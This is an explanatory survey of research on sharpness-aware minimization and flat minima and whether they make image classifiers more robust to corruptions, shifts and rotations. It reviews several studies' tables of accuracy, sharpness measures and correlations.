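Higher clean accuracy explains only part of SAM's gains on ImageNet-C. With SAM, ViT-B/16 lost 23.4 points of accuracy on the damaged photographs instead of 28.0, and Mixer-B/16 lost 28.6 instead of 32.6. The share of clean accuracy that each network kept also rose, from 62% to 71% for ViT-B/16 and from 51% to 63% for Mixer-B/16. This is some of the best evidence that SAM can make a network more robust as well as more accurate.

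SAM also flattened these networks. The top Hessian eigenvalue fell from 739 to 21 for ViT-B/16 and from 1,644 to 23 for Mixer-B/16, compared with 180 for a ResNet-152 trained without SAM. Rescaling of the weights can't account for most of this drop. The weights grew by 31% in the transformer and 97% in the mixer, but multiplying each eigenvalue by the squared size of the weights still leaves about a twentyfold fall in both.

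Without SAM, curvature was especially high in the first layer, which takes the pixels as input. SAM cut that layer's top eigenvalue from 300 to 3.8 in the transformer and from 1,042 to 18 in the mixer. A change in the pixels can have the same effect as a change in the first layer's weights, so flattening this layer might well protect against noise and similar damage. Chen and colleagues didn't test that explanation by flattening the layer on its own.

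### Whether convolution already supplies the benefit

Chen and colleagues noticed that SAM helped most in the networks with the fewest built-in assumptions about images. They conjecture that convolution helps ResNets avoid bad minima during training, because its output shifts with the image and each part of the output depends only on nearby pixels. That would leave SAM less to improve. Transformers and mixers have to learn these patterns from the data.

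If that is right, SAM might make a transformer less sensitive to translation. ViT-B/16 has room to improve because it divides an image into a grid of 16-by-16-pixel patches, so shifting the image by one pixel changes the contents of every patch. Only one translation in 256 moves the image by whole patches in both directions. But the conjecture is about how easily training finds a good minimum, and a network can reach a better minimum without becoming less sensitive to translation.

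One exception to the pattern is ResNet-101x2, which uses convolution throughout yet gained more than ViT-S/32 on all three test sets. Within each family, larger networks generally gained more, and so did transformers with smaller patches. Chen and colleagues report that Mixer-B/16 had a lower training error than ViT-B/16 but a much higher test error. SAM may therefore help most where a network overfits most, and convolution may matter mainly because it limits overfitting.

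Transformers don't always gain the most from SAM when images are changed in other ways, either. Under Zhang and colleagues' pixel attacks, SAM helped the transformer DeiT far less than it helped an 18-layer ResNet.

ImageNet-C includes one mild geometric change, which stretches small regions of the photograph, but the reported accuracy is an average over 19 kinds of damage, mostly changes such as noise, blur and weather. That average could rise by 10 or 15 points without any improvement on shifted or rotated pictures. Chen and colleagues' networks would be good for testing the convolution idea. One could shift the test pictures by a few pixels and see whether SAM makes the transformers' predictions more stable by a larger amount than the ResNets'.

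### Learning more than one feature

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* (Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan, 2024) proposes that SAM helps under distribution shift because it makes a network learn more of the useful features in a picture. For example, a network could recognise a truck by its wheels or its doors. Once SGD has learned the easier feature well enough to label the training pictures, it learns little of the other, so the network fails on later pictures that lack the easier one.

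A small calculation shows how SAM changes this. Suppose a network scores the label "truck" by adding an easy feature of size 3 and a hard feature of size 1, each with a last-layer weight of 1. The score is 4, so the network is already confident. With a logistic loss, the training signal is multiplied by $1/(1+e^4)$, or about 0.018, and both features receive the same small push. Now let SAM take an uphill step of length 0.5 in these two weights:

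| | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the easy feature | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Weight on the hard feature | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Score | 4.00 | 2.42 |
| Multiplier of the training signal | 0.018 | 0.082 |
| Push on the easy feature | 0.018 | 0.043 |
| Push on the hard feature | 0.018 | 0.069 |

The step lowers the weight on the easy feature more than the weight on the hard one, because the easy feature contributes more to the score. This makes the network less confident, so it learns more from a picture it had nearly stopped learning from. The hard feature also now gets a larger update than the easy one. This argument doesn't depend on the final minimum being flat.

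Springer and colleagues tested the idea on four datasets in which two features occur together during training and both predict the label. After training the network, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on its internal representations, using pictures in which the two features were not correlated. The table gives the probe's error with SGD and with SAM, averaged over four runs. FMNIST consists of pictures of clothing.

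| Dataset (easy feature, hard feature) | Easy, SGD / SAM | Hard, SGD / SAM |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour, gender) | 10.9% / 8.7% | 20.9% / 15.1% |
| Waterbirds (bird type, background) | 11.7% / 7.8% | 21.8% / 19.7% |
| CIFAR-MNIST (digit, photograph) | 0.1% / 0.1% | 12.7% / 10.2% |
| FMNIST-MNIST (digit, clothing) | 5.8% / 0.3% | 11.6% / 10.5% |

SAM's error on the hard feature is lower on all four datasets. The difference is about eight standard errors on CelebA and four on CIFAR-MNIST, but only two on Waterbirds and one on FMNIST-MNIST. On CelebA, the error on ordinary test images fell by 0.4 points, so ordinary accuracy barely reflects how much the features improved.

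To find the cause, Springer and colleagues built a small problem in which each point's label can be predicted from either its position on a line or its position on a spiral. SGD labelled the points perfectly but learned the spiral feature poorly. A simplified SAM that perturbs only the last layer learned both features well. The researchers then added SAM's two effects to SGD: the reweighting of examples and the larger updates for the harder feature, the spiral. Each effect alone improved the spiral feature by a similar amount, and together they matched the simplified SAM.

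This shows that, at least in the small problem, a network can learn these better features without explicitly searching for flat minima. It doesn't show that the resulting network was sharp, so flatness could still accompany the improvement. On real photographs, Springer and colleagues confirmed that SAM spreads the training signal more evenly over the examples, but they couldn't measure the signal for each feature separately.

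They also compared SAM with SGD on DomainBed. SAM did better on all 12 domains, by an average of 1.6 points on OfficeHome, 1.3 on PACS and 1.5 on VLCS. However, they trained the probe on labelled pictures from the held-out domain. Cha and colleagues, who did not train on pictures from that domain, found that SAM gained only 0.2 points on PACS. The two studies trained their networks differently, but their results would be consistent if SAM learns features that work in the new domain and the original classifier makes little use of them.

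Learning extra features might help a network classify cropped images. If a crop removes a truck's wheels, a network that has also learned the doors can still recognise the truck. Extra features seem less likely to help with rotation, because it turns the wheels and doors together, and a network that has learned both only in their upright position could fail to detect either.

### Forgetting shortcuts

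In *Forget Sharpness*, Vani, Tung and colleagues (2024) treat SAM's uphill step as a way of briefly forgetting shortcuts, such as using grass in the background to recognise a cow. The gradient at the perturbed weights then depends less on the shortcut, so the next update doesn't strengthen it as much.

They argue that SAM's usual step can also make some shortcuts worse. Suppose a network gives a picture of a cow probabilities of 0.7 for cow, 0.2 for horse and 0.1 for dog. The steepest uphill direction lowers the score for cow and raises the scores for horse and dog in proportion to their probabilities. Horse therefore rises twice as much as dog, and whatever made the picture look like a horse gains influence. Their replacement, output bias forgetting (OBF), either raises the wrong labels equally or pushes all the probabilities towards equality, which raises dog more than horse.

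Vani and colleagues trained transformers and ResNets on ImageNet in nearly the same way as Chen and colleagues, with three runs each. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet categories. Sharpness here means the top Hessian eigenvalue.

| Network and training | Clean | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/32, ordinary | 69.3% | 19.0% | 16.4% | 165.6 |
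| ViT-S/32, SAM | 72.8% | 21.6% | 19.7% | 14.9 |
| ViT-S/32, OBF | 74.5% | 25.3% | 22.6% | 3.9 |
| ViT-S/16, ordinary | 74.3% | 20.3% | 18.2% | 59.0 |
| ViT-S/16, SAM | 78.7% | 25.7% | 24.1% | 2.4 |
| ViT-S/16, OBF | 80.3% | 27.2% | 26.5% | 17.1 |
| ResNet-101, ordinary | 78.4% | 22.9% | 23.5% | 228.1 |
| ResNet-101, SAM | 79.1% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 155.1 |
| ResNet-101, OBF | 79.3% | 24.2% | 25.6% | 170.4 |

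On ViT-S/16, OBF produced a network about seven times sharper than SAM's but more accurate on all three test sets. So the flattest network is not always the most robust, even with the same architecture and training data. On ViT-S/32, OBF's network was both flatter and more accurate than SAM's.

The experiment rules out less than the paper's title suggests. Every OBF network in the table is flatter than the one from ordinary training, and for ViT-S/16 the sharpness fell from 59.0 to 17.1. Flattening a network that far could still help, even if going down to 2.4 brings no further benefit. The top eigenvalue also depends on the network's confidence, and OBF pushes predictions towards equal probabilities during training, so a scale-adjusted measure of sharpness might rank the networks differently.

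OBF beats SAM on changed images partly because it is more accurate in general. With ViT-S/16, it led by 1.6 points on clean photographs, 1.5 on ImageNet-R and 2.4 on ImageNet-Sketch. The evidence for added robustness is stronger with ViT-S/32, where it led by 1.7 points on clean photographs, 3.7 on ImageNet-R and 2.9 on ImageNet-Sketch.

Vani and colleagues also tried to measure forgetting directly. They trained small transformers on CIFAR-10 and estimated how much irrelevant information about each picture the perturbation removed from the predictions. For some thresholds between high and low predicted probabilities, this estimate correlated with accuracy more strongly than flatness did. But they tried 100 thresholds, with ten networks for each kind of perturbation, so the best correlations could partly be luck. They also measured accuracy on ordinary test pictures, not changed ones.

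Like *Forget Sharpness*, *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay* (2026) describes final sharpness as an inconsistent predictor of accuracy on new data. It lists forgetting among the other explanations for SAM's success.

Vani and colleagues distinguish flatness in the weights from flatness across variations in the data, and argue that one doesn't cause the other without further assumptions. For translation, the first layer's weights partly link the two, but the weight change needed to match even a one-pixel shift can be far larger than SAM's usual perturbation.

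## Studies in which sharper models were as robust or more so

In two large comparisons, sharper networks were often as accurate as flatter ones on changed images, and sometimes more so. Neither comparison included a crop-and-rotation test. The networks also differed in learning rate, augmentation or how closely they fitted the training images, and these differences may explain much of the result.

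### Measuring adaptive sharpness in large networks

In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues measured adaptive sharpness, which scales each weight change to the size of the weight, in several hundred networks. For a batch $B$ of training images, their main measure is

$$S = \max_{|\delta_i| \le \rho |w_i|} L_B(w + \delta) - L_B(w) .$$

With $\rho = 0.002$, each weight can change by up to 0.2% of its own value. For networks trained on ImageNet, they computed the measure like this:

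1. Take 2,048 training images without augmentation and split them into eight batches.
2. For each batch, take 20 uphill steps in search of the most harmful weight change. The search method, Auto-PGD, sets its own step size.
3. Subtract the original loss from the highest loss found, and average the results over the batches.

An average-case version replaces the search with 100 random weight changes per batch. Andriushchenko and colleagues computed both versions with and without first adjusting the network's outputs to a standard spread.

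For small $\rho$, the worst-case measure reflects curvature only if the network is at a minimum. Elsewhere the slope of the loss matters more, so a network can look sharp because its training stopped early. Many networks trained on ImageNet never fit their training images completely.

The study compared networks using Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$. Here, $\tau$ is the share of network pairs in which the sharper network has the higher error, minus the share in which it has the lower error. If flat minima help, $\tau$ should be positive. A value of −0.5 means that the sharper network had the lower error in 75% of pairs.

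### Correlations on ImageNet and its variants

Andriushchenko and colleagues used three groups of networks that others had trained. The first contains 56 versions of the transformer ViT-B/16, trained from scratch on ImageNet with different augmentation, weight decay, dropout and learning rates. Their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. The second contains 54 networks of the same design, trained first on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection, and then on ImageNet. The third contains 72 versions of CLIP, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings.

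The table gives $\tau$ between sharpness and test error for the middle of the three radii they tried. "Adjusted" means they standardised the outputs first. ImageNet-V2 is a new set of ordinary test photographs, ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that are hard for networks to classify, and ObjectNet shows household objects with unusual positions, viewpoints and backgrounds.

| Networks and measure | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A | ObjectNet |
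|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, worst-case, adjusted | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| From scratch, worst-case | −0.42 | −0.42 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.41 | −0.45 |
| From scratch, average-case, adjusted | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| From scratch, average-case | −0.44 | −0.43 | −0.28 | −0.32 | −0.47 | −0.47 |
| ImageNet-21k, worst-case, adjusted | −0.48 | −0.48 | −0.46 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.44 |
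| ImageNet-21k, worst-case | −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.11 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| ImageNet-21k, average-case, adjusted | −0.12 | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.08 |
| ImageNet-21k, average-case | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| CLIP, worst-case, adjusted | 0.04 | −0.10 | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| CLIP, worst-case | 0.20 | 0.08 | −0.51 | −0.18 | −0.58 | −0.51 |
| CLIP, average-case, adjusted | −0.21 | −0.32 | −0.02 | −0.27 | −0.06 | −0.21 |
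| CLIP, average-case | 0.06 | 0.03 | −0.34 | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.37 |

With 50 to 70 independent networks, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.1 in either direction, so correlations weaker than 0.2 mean little. Most of the stronger ones are negative, the opposite of what one would expect if flat minima made networks more robust.

For the networks trained from scratch, though, average-case sharpness correlates positively with error on every test set when the outputs are adjusted and negatively when they aren't. The adjusted version seems more relevant to robustness because it doesn't depend on the overall scale of the outputs. Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that low sharpness goes with low error for these networks on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. On the other four test sets, some of the flattest networks still had high error.

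Adjusting the outputs doesn't always favour flatness. For networks trained on ImageNet-21k, it moved the correlations for worst-case sharpness from about zero to between −0.33 and −0.51. These networks also classified images better than those trained only on ImageNet, but had higher worst-case sharpness.

The CLIP results are the strongest evidence against flatness. Worst-case measures of sharpness barely predict accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but the networks that are sharper by those measures do better on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. ObjectNet is the closest of these to a rotation test. But its photographs vary the background and viewpoint as well as the object's position, so its correlation of −0.51 doesn't show how the networks would handle a slightly rotated image.

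The correlation also changed with the radius. For CLIP on ImageNet-R, the adjusted average-case correlation was −0.36 at the smallest radius, −0.02 at the middle one and 0.26 at the largest.

### The learning rate

A high learning rate tends to lead to flatter minima because large steps are unstable in a narrow valley. If the loss is $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$, one step of gradient descent changes $w$ to $(1 - \eta\lambda)w$, which is closer to the minimum only if $\eta\lambda < 2$. At $\lambda = 50$, a learning rate of 0.01 halves the distance to the minimum at every step. A rate of 0.05 overshoots the minimum and multiplies the distance by 1.5 at every step, so the weights leave the valley. At that rate, training can settle only where $\lambda$ is below 40.

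This argument is about plain curvature, but Andriushchenko and colleagues found that adaptive sharpness also tends to fall as the learning rate rises. They saw this in the CLIP networks and in networks they trained from scratch on CIFAR-10.

Fine-tuning CLIP with a high learning rate also lowers its accuracy on drawings and unusual photographs. CLIP learned features that work well on such pictures from a much larger dataset than ImageNet, and a high rate alters those features more. The high rate therefore makes the networks less robust as well as flatter, and Andriushchenko and colleagues suspect that this explains the negative correlations.

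A confound like this can hide a real benefit of flatness. Take nine invented networks, three at each learning rate:

| Learning rate | Sharpness | Error on changed images |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7, 8, 9 | 40%, 41%, 42% |
| Medium | 4, 5, 6 | 45%, 46%, 47% |
| High | 1, 2, 3 | 50%, 51%, 52% |

At each learning rate, the flatter networks have lower error, so $\tau$ is 1. But only 9 of the 36 pairs share a learning rate. In the other 27, the sharper network has the lower error, so $\tau$ over all nine networks is $(9 - 27)/36 = -0.5$, which is about the value for CLIP on ImageNet-R. Someone who saw only the overall correlation might choose the sharpest of the three networks at a given learning rate, which has the highest error.

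We don't know whether the CLIP networks follow this pattern, because their settings varied at random and Andriushchenko and colleagues couldn't sort them into clear groups. They could sort the networks they trained on CIFAR-10, which were 200 ResNet-18s and 200 small transformers with different learning rates, SAM radii, and mixup and augmentation settings. To measure sharpness close to a minimum, they kept only networks with a training error of at most 1%.

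Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation and mixup, flatter networks clearly had lower error on ordinary test images. This pattern disappeared across all the ResNets combined. At one radius, the worst-case correlation was 0.30 with adjusted outputs and −0.36 with unadjusted outputs. For CIFAR-10-C, which has corruptions such as noise and blur, the values were 0.18 and −0.42. Differences between the groups hid the pattern within each group, much as in the invented example.

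The learning rate still varied within each of these groups. A high rate often helps a ResNet trained from scratch, so it could have produced both the flatness and the accuracy. Barsbey and colleagues likewise found that high rates made networks rely less on misleading cues. Flatness could therefore correlate positively with robustness in networks trained from scratch and negatively in fine-tuned ones, even if it had no effect on robustness in either.

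The transformer results give less support to flatness. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried 12 measures of sharpness at four radii each. All 48 correlations with ordinary test error were negative, as were 47 of the 48 with error on CIFAR-10-C, meaning that sharper transformers tended to make fewer errors. These correlations all come from the same networks, so they are far from independent. Even within groups, flatter transformers were not consistently more accurate.

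### Sharper networks after augmentation and SAM

In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis compared training methods for ResNet18, VGG19 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The baseline used no regularisation, while other networks used weight decay or augmentation with random rotations and crops. The comparison included each setup with and without SAM, and every method used the same ten sets of starting weights and the same ten data orders.

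They used three measures of sharpness:

- The Fisher-Rao norm is based on how quickly the loss changes as all the weights grow in proportion.
- Relative flatness is the measure from Petzka and colleagues, computed at the last layer. Despite its name, a higher value means a sharper network.
- SAM-sharpness is the average change in loss at 100 points a tiny distance from the trained weights, divided by SAM's radius $\rho$.

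The study measured robustness as average accuracy on images with noise, compression, altered contrast and similar corruptions, at five levels of severity. It also measured calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy, and how often networks trained from different seeds disagree. None of these measures tests robustness to crops and rotations, although the augmented networks were trained on both.

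The table gives averages for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy is the reported test accuracy plus the reported gap between training and test accuracy.

| Training | Training accuracy | Clean | Corrupted | Fisher-Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100.0% | 72.0% | 58.6% | 0.032 | 35 |
| SAM | 100.0% | 79.4% | 66.3% | 0.107 | 75 |
| Weight decay | 100.0% | 72.1% | 58.6% | 0.065 | 60 |
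| Weight decay and SAM | 100.0% | 80.2% | 67.1% | 0.127 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 68.8% | 3.940 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 71.4% | 5.571 | 4,971 |

The baseline network is the flattest and among the least accurate, while the one trained with augmentation and SAM is the sharpest and most accurate. Chance can't explain this, because on both of these measures of sharpness, all ten networks trained with each of the other methods were sharper than the baseline network that had the same starting weights.

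But most of this is a difference in general accuracy. Corruption lowers the baseline's accuracy by 13.4 points and the sharpest network's by 19.4. SAM alone raises clean accuracy by 7.4 points and corrupted accuracy by 7.7, so it barely changes the drop from corruption. The baseline is also weak for this design, since Liu and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 94% on the same dataset without a curvature penalty.

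The TinyImageNet results are a better example of a sharper network that is also more robust. Augmentation raised ResNet18's accuracy on clean images only from 50.3% to 50.8%, but raised its accuracy on corrupted images from 28.3% to 34.5%. Its sharpness, measured by the Fisher-Rao norm, rose from 0.5 to 25.9.

This comparison is problematic because the two networks fit their training data so differently. Training accuracy was almost 100% for the baseline and only 71% for the augmented network. As noted earlier, greater confidence on the training images can by itself make a network flatter.

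The Fisher-Rao norm depends heavily on this confidence. Suppose a two-class network scores the right class 4 higher than the wrong one. If we scale up its outputs, the loss initially falls at a rate of $4/(1 + e^4)$, or 0.072. If the gap is 10, the rate is $10/(1 + e^{10})$, or 0.00045, about 160 times smaller. Multiplying the outputs by 2.5 widens the gap from 4 to 10 without changing any predicted label. Much of the hundredfold rise in the norm with augmentation could therefore come from lower confidence.

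Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis also seem to have used augmented images to measure the sharpness of the networks trained with augmentation. They defend this by showing that VGG19's loss surface looks much the same when plotted with augmented and with standard images. But they warn elsewhere that such plots show only two directions and can disagree with the sharpness measures. Andriushchenko and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring every network on the same unaltered images. When they used augmented images for ResNets, the results changed little at small radii, but at the largest radius the correlation with test error fell to −0.74.

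Lower confidence might also explain why SAM made these networks sharper, whereas Chen and colleagues found that SAM greatly reduced the top Hessian eigenvalue. The two studies used different measures and training recipes, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Researchers also disagree about whether augmentation leads to sharper minima, and *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* argues that it leads to flatter ones.

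Flatter VGG19 networks did better in the same study's comparison of learning rates, even though sharper networks did better in its comparison of training methods. Raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01 on CIFAR-10 made the baseline about nine times flatter by the relative-flatness measure. Clean accuracy rose from 78.2% to 86.5% and corrupted accuracy from 64.3% to 71.5%. At the higher rate, adding weight decay made the network much sharper and lowered both accuracies by about three points.

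Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis accept that no single level of sharpness is best and mention Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups reverses a trend. Across 240 networks for each convolutional design, they found that flatness was associated with a small generalisation gap among the unregularised networks but not among those trained with augmentation and SAM.

Mason-Williams, Ekholm and Huszár (2024) found in *Explicit Regularisation, Sharpness and Calibration* that well-calibrated networks typically had sharper minima than the baselines. An overconfident network is badly calibrated, and its very low training loss can make it look flat, so this result may also reflect confidence.

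### Why a complex function might need a sharper minimum

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis explain their results by the complexity of the function a network learns. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had argued that flat minima take fewer bits to describe because their weights need less precision. By the same reasoning, a function that needs precise weights will be found at a sharp minimum. If a task requires such a function, the best network for that task may be at a sharp minimum.

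They illustrate the idea with functions whose minima are known. The trace at the minimum is 4 for $x^2 + y^2$ and 1,002 for Rosenbrock's function, which has a narrow curved valley. These traces describe curvature in the function's inputs, not in a network's weights. The researchers then trained small networks to fit the functions and found that the networks' sharpness varied with the function.

Their experiment with two circles is more convincing. The researchers trained small networks to separate 100 points, half on an outer circle and half on an inner one. They enlarged the inner circle in steps, until its radius was 90% of the outer one's, and trained 100 networks at each step. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, but the networks became sharper, by both the Fisher-Rao norm and relative flatness, as the inner circle grew.

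The sharper networks here had not memorised noise, so a network can be sharp without overfitting. Networks trained on randomly changed labels were also sharp, and far sharper when measured by relative flatness.

But the sharper networks trained on the circles are less robust to small changes in the input, because their circles are closer together. If the outer radius is 1 and the inner one 0.5, a boundary halfway between them is 0.25 from either class. With an inner radius of 0.9, it is only 0.05 away, so a much smaller movement can change the label. The sharper networks are as good as their task allows, so flatness could still be useful among networks trained for the same task.

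An image classifier trained on rotated images might face a similar problem. It has to give the same label to many more pictures, some of which may lie close to pictures of another class. It might then need tighter boundaries than a network trained only on upright images, which would make it sharper. That would explain the augmented networks' sharpness without relying on confidence. Comparing augmented and ordinary networks at the same training loss could separate the two explanations.

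### Other measures and other data

Defenders of flatness can reply that these studies used the wrong measure. Adaptive sharpness doesn't change when one weight is multiplied by a number and another is divided by it, if this preserves the network's function. But transformers have further symmetries, as *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) notes. For example, attention layers use the product of two weight matrices, $W_QW_K^\top$. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $W_Q$ by $W_QA$ and $W_K$ by $W_K(A^{-1})^\top$ leaves this product unchanged. The replacement mixes the weights, so it can change adaptive sharpness even though the network computes the same function. Most of the networks with negative correlations were transformers.

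Several newer measures reportedly do better. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) uses the entropy of the Hessian, which depends on how evenly curvature is spread across directions, and reports a strong correlation with generalisation. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) measures how stable a network remains under updates like SAM's. Over 1,152 networks, this stability correlated with the generalisation gap better than the fixed measures did. The measure in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) stays the same under any smooth rewriting of the weights that preserves the function. But on CIFAR-10, generalisation did not vary consistently with it across learning rates, so a better measure doesn't necessarily remove that confound.

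These newer results concern generalisation, and a measure that predicts it well may still be poor at predicting how networks handle rotated images. Also, if researchers try many measures until one correlates with accuracy, the correlation may hold only for the networks used to choose it.

Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that no measure can work for all data. They studied a linear rule in which each coefficient is the product of two weights, as in the earlier two-weight network. For suitably scaled data, one average-case measure equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and the matching worst-case measure equals the largest absolute value. Compare these rules:

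| Coefficients | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 2 |

The average-case measure ranks the first rule as flatter, while the worst-case measure ranks the second as flatter. The average-case measure is the better guide when only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case measure is better when all of them matter about equally. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 such models on a task where 90% of the inputs were irrelevant. Even with the appropriate measure, the rank correlation with test loss was about 0.8. Nobody knows which measure is appropriate for photographs.

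Flatness may also matter more for some kinds of data. *From Sharpness to Better Generalization for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports a link between sharpness and generalisation in detectors of fake speech, especially when the new recordings differ greatly from the training data. SAM lowered sharpness and generally improved robustness. However, the measured sharpness rose under distribution shift, which suggests that it was partly computed on the new recordings. If so, a detector could look sharp simply because it fails on those recordings.

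### Networks that differ only in their seed

If flatness helps only when other settings are fixed, the benefit should appear among runs that differ only in their random seed. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared 50 such runs of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The networks were about equally accurate on ordinary sentences but differed widely on HANS, a test set built to defeat shortcuts such as assuming that two sentences with the same words mean the same thing. On its word-overlap questions, error ranged from 45% to 95%.

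Flatter networks did no better on these questions. The correlation between sharpness and error was −0.09 to −0.24 for worst-case measures of sharpness and −0.16 to −0.58 for average-case ones. On another part of HANS, the average-case correlations were positive, at 0.05 to 0.24. The learning rate was the same in every run, so it can't explain the negative correlations.

Within each method, Zou and colleagues' rotated-digit runs also differed only in their seed, and the flatter networks were more accurate at all six angles. Fixing the settings therefore isn't enough to settle whether flatter networks are more robust. The digit networks were small and trained from scratch, while BERT had already learned from a large body of text, so its robustness may depend more on how much of that earlier learning it retains. The digits are the closer case for rotated images, but runs with different seeds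 can still differ in training loss as well as sharpness.

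## Training on moved and rotated images

Training classifiers on moved and rotated images has produced much larger gains in robustness to these changes than any flat-minimum method. On CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues' standard network had a worst-case accuracy of 2.8% under combined rotations and translations, while one they trained on altered images reached 59.9%. Changing the network's design can also help, at least with translation. By some measures, data augmentation also leads to flatter minima, so flatness and robustness could be correlated even if neither causes the other.

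### Familiar and unfamiliar changes

A network trained with random crops has already learned from translated pictures. *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) uses crops typical for CIFAR-10, which are made by adding four black pixels to every side of the picture and cutting out a window of 32 by 32 pixels at random. The window has $9 \times 9 = 81$ possible positions, which shift the picture by up to four pixels in each direction and fill any gap with black. Over 160 passes through the data, each training picture appears about twice at every position on average.

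Engstrom and colleagues moved CIFAR-10 pictures by at most three pixels, so every whole-pixel shift in that range is among the 81 crops. For a network trained on those crops, their translation test applies familiar shifts to new photographs. If SAM beat SGD on this test, the most likely reason would be that SAM classifies new photographs better in general. A high score would be little evidence of how well the network handles alterations missing from the training pictures.

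ImageNet networks also usually train on random crops, yet shifting an image by a single pixel still changes some of the labels they predict. Testing these networks on crops therefore fairly measures their stability, but not how they handle kinds of alterations they haven't seen in training.

Cropping doesn't rotate pictures, so rotation may still be new to a network trained on crops, unless its training also included AutoAugment or a similar method that rotates some pictures. Very small rotations are partly familiar from cropping. A 5-degree rotation moves the edge of a CIFAR-10 picture by 1.4 pixels, well within the range of the crops, although it moves opposite edges in opposite directions, while a crop shifts the whole picture in one direction. To test shifts that the network didn't see in training, an experimenter could train without crops or move the test pictures by eight pixels instead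 of three.

### What augmentation is worth in extra pictures

Geiping and colleagues measured how many extra training pictures would improve accuracy as much as augmentation does. They trained ResNet-18 with augmentation on 48,000 pictures from CINIC-10, a larger dataset similar to CIFAR-10, and compared it with networks trained without augmentation on up to 192,000 pictures. A value of 2 means augmentation raised accuracy as much as doubling the number of real pictures. The table gives values for new CINIC-10 pictures and for CIFAR-10-C, which contains corrupted pictures. "Unlimited" means that, according to the fitted curve, no number of extra CINIC-10 pictures would match the augmentation.

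| Augmentation | New pictures | Corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flips | 1.88 | 0.63 |
| Random crops | 2.59 | 0.67 |
| Flips and crops | 3.79 | 0.25 |
| Random changes of perspective | 2.50 | Unlimited |
| Blur | 0.76 | Unlimited |

Random crops raise accuracy on ordinary test data about as much as 76,000 extra pictures would, but on corrupted pictures they do worse than no augmentation. The second column exaggerates small differences in accuracy. Extra CINIC-10 pictures barely help with corruption, so a slight change in accuracy can correspond to a huge change in the number of pictures.

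Blurring training images helps on CIFAR-10-C because several of its corruptions are kinds of blur. Changes of perspective may help for a similar reason, since they, like rotations, blur the image slightly, whereas crops do not. If so, blur and perspective changes both help mainly by making the training images more like the test images.

In another experiment, Geiping and colleagues took one CIFAR-10 photograph from each of the ten classes and made each class entirely out of rotated copies of its photograph. They trained the network on some angles and tested it on others. Random crops greatly improved its accuracy, even though no rotation produces a cropped picture. The crops also helped when the test used rotated copies of other CIFAR-10 photographs.

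We can't tell from this experiment whether crops would help a network cope with rotation if it had trained only on upright pictures, because this network had also trained on rotated ones. With only ten photographs to learn from, it could easily overfit, and the crops may have helped only by making that harder.

### Flatness after random augmentation

Geiping and colleagues measured flatness by moving the trained network's weights in random directions until the loss on unaltered images reached 1.0. They scaled each move to the size of the network's filters, which addresses the simplest form of the rescaling objection. They then averaged the distances, so a higher number means a flatter minimum.

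They compared several ways of supplying the altered copies. Normally the computer makes a new randomly altered copy each time it uses a picture. With fixed copies, it makes four altered copies of each picture before training and reuses them. With grouped copies, each batch contains several altered copies of the same picture, which makes the gradient less noisy. The table shows the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the flatness without augmentation was 11.4. RandAugment and TrivialAugment apply alterations chosen at random from a list.

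| Augmentation | New random copies | Fixed copies | Grouped copies | Fixed and grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 16.3 | 10.1 | 11.9 | 8.2 |
| RandAugment, flips and crops | 18.7 | 11.6 | 13.4 | 8.1 |
| TrivialAugment, flips and crops | 20.1 | 16.3 | 16.1 | 10.4 |

New random copies gave the flattest network with all three augmentations. Late in training, they also made the gradient vary more from batch to batch. With flips and crops, its standard deviation was 24.7, compared with 13.2 without augmentation. This greater variation fits Keskar and colleagues' explanation of why small batches lead to flatter minima.

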